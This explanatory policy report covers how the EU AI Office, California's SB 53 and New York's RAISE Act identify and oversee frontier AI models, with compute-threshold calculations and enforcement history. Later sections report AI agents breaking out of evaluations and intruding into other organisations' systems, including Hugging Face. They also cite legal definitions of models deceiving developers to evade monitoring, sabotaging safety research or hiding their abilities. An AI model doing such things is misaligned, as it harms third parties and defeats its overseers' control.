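The Commission could list each model on the day it reaches the market and publish the model's compute in broad bands. It could keep rebuttals confidential but publish a summary of its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Most of the objections to listing would then no longer apply, because the existence of a released model is already public.

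Publishing compute in bands would hide much of what an exact figure reveals. If the model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP were listed in a band of 1 to 3 × 10^25, a rival could infer only that the training data was between 17 and 50 trillion tokens. The band would not help a company that modifies this model, because a third of the band's lower end is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit that already applies when the compute is unknown. For a model in a band of 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, the company could safely use up to 10^25 FLOP, three times as much.

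A summary of reasons could leave out the sensitive parts of a rebuttal. For the firm with a forecast score of 59, the Commission could write that the model's compute was slightly over the threshold and that it scored well behind the leaders on several general tests. It would not need to give the scores or describe the smaller models. Customers might find the summary unflattering, but they could reach the same view by testing the model themselves.

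These summaries would also show later firms how much evidence they need. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety depends on decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them. A summary could reveal some of them by stating which models the provider chose for comparison and whether it gave its own model the same tools.

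A list tied to release would omit models that firms never release, even though outsiders know least about them. The Commission could publish the number of unreleased models that firms have notified, without naming them. That would at least show whether powerful internal models were common, and would reveal little about any one firm unless very few firms were notifying.

The Commission could probably do all this under the present Act, which already requires the list. Neither Article 52 nor Article 78 forbids bands or summaries that protect genuine secrets. The Commission also has experience publishing the names of firms it designates under the EU's platform laws. For released models, the middle course would give outsiders most of the benefit of a prompt list at little commercial cost.

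### Requests for documents

Until the Commission publishes a list, people can try to obtain one under the EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation. The regulation lets any EU citizen or resident request documents the Commission holds, including those received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases.

The Commission can refuse to release a document if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This exception does not apply if disclosure would harm public security. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission should release the rest.

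A request for a complete notification would probably fail. The Court of Justice has allowed the Commission to presume that opening its merger files would harm the companies involved, partly because merger law has its own confidentiality rules. The Commission could argue that Article 78 supports the same presumption for AI notifications, but it is unclear whether the courts would agree.

A narrower request has better prospects. If the AI Office keeps an internal register, someone could ask for only the names of the released models in it, with everything else blacked out. The regulation covers only existing documents, so the Commission would not have to create a register. But it must give reasons for refusing a request, so an unsuccessful applicant might still learn why the Commission withheld the names.

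## Deciding whether you are covered in California and New York

Firms assess for themselves whether California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act covers them, and neither law requires them to report the compute figure they relied on to anyone. SB 53 applies from January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and the RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Both laws use compute and revenue thresholds, so the assessment takes less judgement than the EU's test of capabilities. Firms also have no rebuttal to prepare, because a model above the compute threshold is covered however poorly it performs.

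### California's test

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to frontier developers, meaning firms that have trained or started training a frontier model. The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model (much the same as the AI Act's general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's compute presumption, and the firm in the earlier 16,000-chip example would need about six months to reach it.

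The computing total under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 has no annex like the Commission's, so the developer has to work out the details itself. Reinforcement learning fairly clearly counts because the statute names it, and this presumably includes the computing used to generate the model's attempts during training.

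It is harder to tell whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Suppose a firm uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private text for the model to learn from. By the EU's method, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. The Californian definition does not mention data generation, so the firm could count only the 8.5 × 10^25 and conclude that it is not covered. But the definition only lists what the total "shall include", and the state's Attorney General could argue that the total also includes compute used to generate data for the training run. SB 53 also has no 30% margin for error in estimates. A firm that carefully estimates 9.5 × 10^25 but ends up using 1.02 × 10^26 is still a frontier developer.

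A company that modifies someone else's model is probably not covered unless it uses the threshold amount of compute itself. If it takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24, the result may well be a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount, and this company has used a hundredth of that amount.

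The word "intends" also determines when coverage begins. A firm that starts a training run it expects to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, months before the run reaches that total.

The revenue test then separates large frontier developers, which have most of the duties, from the rest. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A frontier developer with $20 million in sales is therefore large if it belongs to a car manufacturer with $5 billion in sales. The revenue does not have to come from AI or from California. An investor with a minority stake is not an affiliate unless the stake gives it control, which SB 53 does not define.

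Neither test measures the model's capabilities. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be the most capable in the world and still fall outside SB 53, though it would be in the EU's upper tier. The legislature accepted this gap knowingly, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

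### What coverage requires

| Duty in California | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
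| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days of discovery | The same |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |

Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

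The framework must describe how the firm approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the model's parameters). If the firm materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A firm must issue a transparency report only when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available for others to use. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing is not deployment. A model that never leaves the company therefore needs no report, but a large developer's framework must still cover it. The developer sends the quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, and may set a different reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing.

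The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the firm must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state. These reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

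Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose information to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the firm has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee sues and proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the firm must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

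### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may black out parts of the documents it publishes if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody approves redactions in advance, but the Attorney General could presumably seek the full text in a lawsuit.

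SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation. This defence does not excuse a failure to follow the framework, even if the firm sincerely believed it was complying.

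Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.05% of that revenue, although one episode could involve several violations. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

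### New York's version

The RAISE Act began as a different law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's text, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The 10^26 threshold, the rule on what counts towards it, the $500 million test and the definition of an affiliate are all the same, and so are the rules on redactions and misleading statements. A firm that has done the Californian assessment has therefore done most of New York's. These are the main differences:

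| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the state | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Framework | Describes how the firm "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the firm "handles" them |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
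| Different schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer sets it | The state must agree |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts.

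New York's 72-hour limit can require a firm to report an incident before it has finished investigating. If the firm's engineers have good reason on a Monday morning to think that a model caused an injury, the report is due by Thursday morning, even if the investigation will take another two weeks. The firm can amend the report later.

### Registration in New York

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licence, the statement does not need the state's approval. It gives the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. For a private company, the owners include anyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially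 changes. It must also pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law.

The Act does not list training compute, revenue or model names among the contents of a statement. The state may ask for more, but the listed contents alone would not show an official whether any firm had applied the two thresholds correctly.

Filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026, the governor announced that registration would start in November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The online portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The first internal-use summaries come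 later. The department wants them within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due on 30 April.

DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but no list appeared to be public in early December. Bot Mutiny notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered companies. The Paypers lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms that must register, and hardly anyone would dispute that those two are covered.

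A large developer that does not file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any share of the costs it owes. The Attorney General could probably also sue for up to $1 million, since the Act requires the firm to transmit the disclosure statement. The daily penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, but a court would most likely read it as a large developer's frontier model. As of The Paypers' report, a state spokesperson had declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered firms would work.

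New York is only now hiring the staff who would look for those firms. Gov. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Attorney General created a unit to lead enforcement of the Act on 17 November, and it was still hiring lawyers ten days later, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

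### Whether federal law has displaced either statute

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. By early December 2026, no federal statute had preempted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts so far. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House proposed a framework for legislation. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the commission can preempt state law at all.

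The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, is the bill that would affect the two laws most directly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, as the two states do. The original version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place. Someone would then have to decide whether, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline is more protective than the federal rule. The full text of the revised version was still not public at the end of November, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both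 houses takes over in January. A firm deciding now whether to register should assume that both state laws apply.

### Three firms, three jurisdictions

Suppose three firms each release one model in California, New York and the EU in early 2027, and synthetic data does not affect their compute totals. Firm A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Firms B and C each used 2 × 10^26. In 2026, B and its affiliates had $300 million in revenue, and C and its affiliates had $2 billion.

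| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed to be in the upper tier; must notify |
| Firm B | Frontier developer: basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Frontier developer: basic transparency report, incident reports; no registration | As for A |
| Firm C | Large frontier developer: all duties | Large frontier developer: all duties, and registration | As for A |

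Firm A has no duties under the California and New York laws, whatever its revenue. Revenue makes no difference in the EU either, where Firm A has the same upper-tier duties as Firm C, though it used less than a sixth of the compute. Its best chance of avoiding those duties is a rebuttal.

A developer's duties in the two states depend heavily on its revenue. Firm B's model took as much compute as C's and may be just as dangerous, but B needs no safety framework and never has to assess catastrophic risk for either state. In the EU, B must evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. The states treat smaller companies differently because of cost, which California's legislature wanted to keep from burdening them. This makes more sense for a young company with few staff than for one that could afford a training run of this size, which would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the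 Commission's early-2025 estimate for 10^25 FLOP.

B's position can also change without any new training. If its revenue rises to $700 million in 2027, it becomes large on 1 January 2028 and needs a framework and a New York registration from that day, because neither law has a grace period for newly large firms. A takeover could have the same effect sooner. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue buys B in June 2027, and the two had $700 million between them in 2026. On the most natural reading, B becomes large on the day of the purchase, because the definition is based on what the developer "together with its affiliates" earned in 2026, and the buyer is now an affiliate. B could argue that the companies were not affiliates in 2026.

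### Frameworks and complaints in 2026

California's legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. It is much harder to name a firm that should have published a framework and has not. Xiaomi, for example, has sales far above $500 million from phones and other products. If its MiMo-V2.6-Pro took more than 10^26 operations to train, Xiaomi is a large frontier developer. If it took fewer, Xiaomi may owe California nothing. Someone who found no framework on its website could not tell whether Xiaomi had failed to publish one or did not have to.

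When a framework exists, outsiders can compare it with what the firm does. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did this in February 2026 with OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. It claimed this violated SB 53.

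OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

If the clarification in the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI complied. If it narrowed the commitment, the Midas Project could call it a material change, for which SB 53 requires a new version of the framework and a published justification. A court would have to decide what the ambiguous commitment meant, relying mainly on testimony from OpenAI, which wrote it. No public enforcement action over the complaint appears to have followed, so it is unclear how strictly California will interpret such documents.

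A more serious episode that summer was a hacking intrusion by one of OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face. It lasted several days, according to a letter that a group of state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on 4 August 2026 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Under SB 53, an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The agent was taking a safety evaluation at the time, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether that evaluation was such a test. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI filed a report.

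The attorneys general could act without settling these coverage questions. They argued that OpenAI may have violated laws including those on consumer protection and data privacy, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Legal 500 finds the same pattern in other state cases against AI companies. These older laws do not depend on how much compute a model took, so they are easier to use against a firm whose coverage is in doubt.

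### Promises that the firm writes itself

The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint shows the main advantage of publication. A small group with no legal powers could compare a framework with a safety report and object within days, and OpenAI had to answer in public. Under the AI Act, most of the equivalent material goes to the AI Office, and outsiders may never see it.

SB 53's weakness is that it penalises a firm for departing from its framework but hardly at all for writing an undemanding one. Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every model before release, and a rival promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip it once, only the first has clearly broken the law. Lawyers are therefore likely to advise firms to promise less. New York requires a firm to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives officials grounds to object to a vague framework,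 but that requirement sets no minimum level of safety either.

Legal duties and reputation both limit the drift towards weaker promises. A developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change with reasons, so critics can compare the versions, and a later change does not excuse an earlier breach. Customers and employees also read these documents, and a developer that sells itself as careful could lose their trust if it weakens its promises.

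None of this helps with a firm that has concluded it is not covered. Such a firm publishes nothing, and California keeps no register. A firm's absence from New York's list will not prove a breach, because the firm may be below the threshold.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It must consider how easily a firm can tell in advance that it is covered, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Outsiders can check the revenue test fairly well, at least for listed companies that publish accounts, but they have difficulty checking the compute test for closed models.

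Until that changes, a correction is most likely to come from someone inside the firm. The engineer who knows how long the chips ran may not be a "covered employee" under SB 53, because managing compute is a different job from managing the risk of safety incidents. However, SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees who report violations. New York's Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the Attorney General has encouraged AI workers to come forward, but they would have to rely on other laws if their employer retaliated.

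## How the AI Office checks reports and finds models that were not notified

The AI Office has stronger powers than either American state to check what a developer reports about its own model. It can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. But it has to direct both powers at a particular provider, so they are much more useful for checking a notification it has received than for finding a model that was never notified.

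### Checking a notification

If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and accepts that its model belongs in the upper tier, the notification needs little checking, because a 30% error would still leave the model above the threshold. If the Office has doubts, it can ask for the inputs to both of the Commission's methods and compare the results.

A notification that includes a rebuttal deserves closer scrutiny, because the provider then benefits from low benchmark scores and from training compute only slightly over 10^25 FLOP. The Office would want the raw test results, a list of the tools the model could use, and the same information about the rival models in the comparison.

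To check reports and find models that were not notified, the AI Office relies mainly on requests for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documentation that the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must include the compute used for training, so a lower-tier provider should already have the figure that would show whether its model belongs in the upper tier. The Office can still request this figure from providers of open-source models that are exempt from the documentation requirement.

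Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is often quicker.

An Article 91 request relies on the provider's own answer, so a firm that forgot to count synthetic data in its estimate will probably forget it again in its reply. Article 91 also covers only the provider, so the Office cannot use it to get invoices from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview staff, but these apply to certain AI systems, including those that a firm builds on its own model. The Office could perhaps visit OpenAI about ChatGPT, but whether it could use the visit to read the underlying model's training records is untested.

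### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. It can assess compliance when the answers to an information request are insufficient, or it can investigate the systemic risks of a model in the upper tier. If the dispute is about whether the model belongs in that tier, the compliance ground is safer, and it requires the Office to request information before evaluating the model. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

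The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out how much access the Office can demand:

- the interface that customers use, or the provider's internal version
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The Commission can require up to the same access as the provider's own employees have, and it can specify a minimum speed. Without a minimum speed, a provider could technically comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging where necessary to protect the evaluation. The provider could otherwise use the logs to see which questions the Office asked and train the next version to answer them well.

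Through the customer interface, the Office can test the model only with its safeguards on, and the model may be able to do much more without them. With the weights, the Office can count the parameters exactly and run the model with its own tools. But testing can't measure training compute directly. Two models with identical designs may have taken very different amounts of compute if one trained on ten times as much text. An evaluation can help settle whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but the Office needs the firm's records to settle a dispute over compute.

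The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. This flexibility is probably useful, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the firms that build them. The Commission can also appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly.

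### Finding a model that nobody reported

None of this helps until the Office suspects a particular firm. Suspicion can come from several places.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Evidence that a model meets an upper-tier condition | Models the experts have never seen |
| Reports under the code of practice | A signatory's plans and forecasts, including for models below the compute threshold | Firms that did not sign |
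| Complaints from downstream firms | Missing documentation, and capabilities that customers notice | Training compute and unreleased models |
| Whistleblowers | Chip numbers, length of training, internal models, a decision not to notify | Anything that no insider reports |
| Outside compute estimates | A rough total for a released model | Private synthetic data and internal models |

The scientific panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The second ground covers models that should have been notified but were not. An alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. It doesn't classify the model, but it gives the Commission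 a basis for using its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider an information request when it needs facts for its own work. No alert appears to have become public.

The code of practice works best for firms that already cooperate. As Soares notes, Meta did not sign it, so there is no guarantee that Meta will produce forecasts like those that signatories put in their safety frameworks.

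Downstream firms have a right to complain under Article 89(2). If the Commission opened proceedings because of such a complaint, it must let the complainant comment before closing them. These firms use the model every day and know whether the provider has given them the documentation they need. But their products depend on the provider, so they have good reason to complain only about serious problems.

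Insiders can supply evidence that the other sources lack. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the whistleblower tool, which lets people who work in the industry report confidentially. The ideal report of a missing notification would give the dates of the training run, the number of chips and the internal estimate that somebody decided not to send. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation, but most of the relevant firms are outside Europe, and an engineer in San Francisco would struggle to enforce that protection against a Californian employer.

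### Outside compute estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute from whatever information is available. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch can base its estimate on multiplying the two. Otherwise, it may use reports about the hardware or infer compute from the model's performance.

Its best-known estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, whose compute OpenAI never disclosed. Unofficial reports put the training run at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their peak speed. An A100 has a peak of 312 teraFLOP per second, so with 95 days and 34% utilisation the hardware formula gives:

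25,000 × 8,208,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch's central estimate of the model's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, and the bottom is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. This was one of the most studied models, and estimates for less famous closed models usually rest on less evidence.

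Outside estimates also tend to leave out the same things a careless provider would. Outsiders can sometimes learn how long the main training run lasted, but rarely how much private text another model generated for it, so the legal total may be higher than a good outside estimate of the main run. However, a report of how many chips a firm was using may include experiments and evaluations that don't count toward the legal total.

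### A worked case

Suppose a firm sells a closed model in the EU and has notified nothing. Press reports mention 10,000 H100 chips, but nobody outside knows how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran. An outside analyst assumes 30 to 70 days and 30% to 50% utilisation:

Low: 10,000 × 2,592,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.30 ≈ 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP

High: 10,000 × 6,048,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.50 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

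Most of the range is above the threshold. If every point on a logarithmic scale between the two ends were equally likely, the chance that the model passed 10^25 would be:

ln(3 / 1) ÷ ln(3 / 0.8) ≈ 0.83

Those are good odds for opening an inquiry, but not for a finding that the firm broke the law. The Office would probably proceed in this order:

1. Check its own records. The firm may have notified under another model name, or the Commission may have accepted a rebuttal that it never published.
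2. Ask the firm informally. It may have a simple explanation, for instance that it used half the chips for other work.
3. Send a request for information that asks for the inputs as well as the total: parameters, tokens, chip-hours, utilisation, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, and the dated estimate from before training.
4. Compare the answers from the two methods, and ask about any difference.
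5. If the answers are still insufficient, evaluate the model.

Say the firm replies that its model is dense, with 120 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula that is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But its hardware records show the 10,000 chips running for 45 days at 38% utilisation:

10,000 × 3,888,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.38 ≈ 1.46 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips did 5.4 × 10^24 more operations than the formula gives. If the firm used all of these for evaluations and discarded experiments, none of them count and the firm had nothing to notify. If it used as little as 15% of them for reinforcement learning or for producing private text that the model later trained on, the total that counts is over 10^25.

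To resolve this, the Office would need the computing cluster's scheduling records, which show which job used which chips and for how long. It would also need the data records to see whether the generated text was used in training. Suppose these records show that 3 × 10^24 of the unexplained operations produced training data. The total is then 1.22 × 10^25, and the Commission can designate the model because the developer did not submit a notification. It may then impose a fine.

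The firm may have deleted the records, or may never have labelled its computing jobs clearly. The Office could then evaluate the model on the ground that the information was insufficient, instead of continuing to argue about compute. The Commission could designate the model under Annex XIII if the results and the model's market reach justified that. However, the upper-tier duties would apply only from the designation, so a firm with poor records could end up better off than one with good records. The Commission could limit that advantage by penalising incomplete answers.

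### Staff and money

This work requires people who can read a cluster's logs and run demanding tests, and the Office has few of them. In the last week of July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, put the unit that supervises the most advanced models at 37. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 of the Office's 145 staff, and that a separate regulation and compliance team had 34. The figures of 36, 37 and 38 are probably slightly different counts of the same unit.

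The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, but Soares adds that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. They are therefore better left out of any count of current staff, although AP reported the expansion as already happening.

The safety team's 38 people would amount to fewer than four for each of the ten or so firms that Commissioner Virkkunen counts as having the most advanced models. They also have to read safety frameworks and incident reports, and look for firms that have filed nothing. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* includes an estimate that the enforcement work would probably need more than 150 people, and attributes slow recruitment largely to EU pay scales that cannot match AI industry salaries. tportal reports that the unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

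The Office can fill some of the gap with contractors. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. The adviser should help the Office judge technical evidence, but could not audit the training records of ten companies alone.

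### What the Office has done since August 2026

The first requests for information have been reported as sent on either 24 or 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was online by 26 August and reported Virkkunen's confirmation that the Commission had used its powers that week. 29 August was also a Saturday.

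One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 firms that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

The requests to those 30 firms are the closest thing on record to a search for providers that had failed to report. The Office could find these firms because training-data summaries must be public, so anyone can see when one is missing, whereas a missing notification is not visible in this way. The extra questions for systemic-risk providers may not have helped find unreported models either. If the Office sent them only to providers whose models it already knew were in the upper tier, a firm that had wrongly left its model out of that tier would have received only the easier questionnaire.

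The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a simple request creates no duty to reply for the AI systems that the Office supervises, although a misleading reply can lead to a fine. But Mondaq treats requests to providers of general-purpose models as binding. All the recipients had answered by early November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, so none of them tested whether they had to reply.

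On 9 October, Virkkunen met the scientific panel to discuss incidents over the summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about those incidents, asking how many there had been, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the firms had changed since. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that information requests are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow. Uuk reports that the Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement on 16 November.

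By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any breach of the Act by a provider of a general-purpose model. In July, before the Commission's powers began, EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine its Mythos model, while the Commission was still struggling to agree terms for a voluntary test that would keep sensitive information from the company. The Commission's new power to have logging switched off would solve part of that problem.

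### How the Commission learned of the incidents

The incidents are a test of how far the Office depends on what firms choose to tell it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission.

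The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials later said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public. For the Hugging Face incident, that can only mean before OpenAI's role became public. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it, so OpenAI could not have told the Commission about its role before the announcement.

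Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs. Three of them involved unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the earliest of these runs dated from April. Prompt disclosure after such a review is welcome, but this disclosure came months after some of the events.

OpenAI handled another incident, known as RubyGems, less formally. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no official incident report. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so the missing report does not by itself prove a breach.

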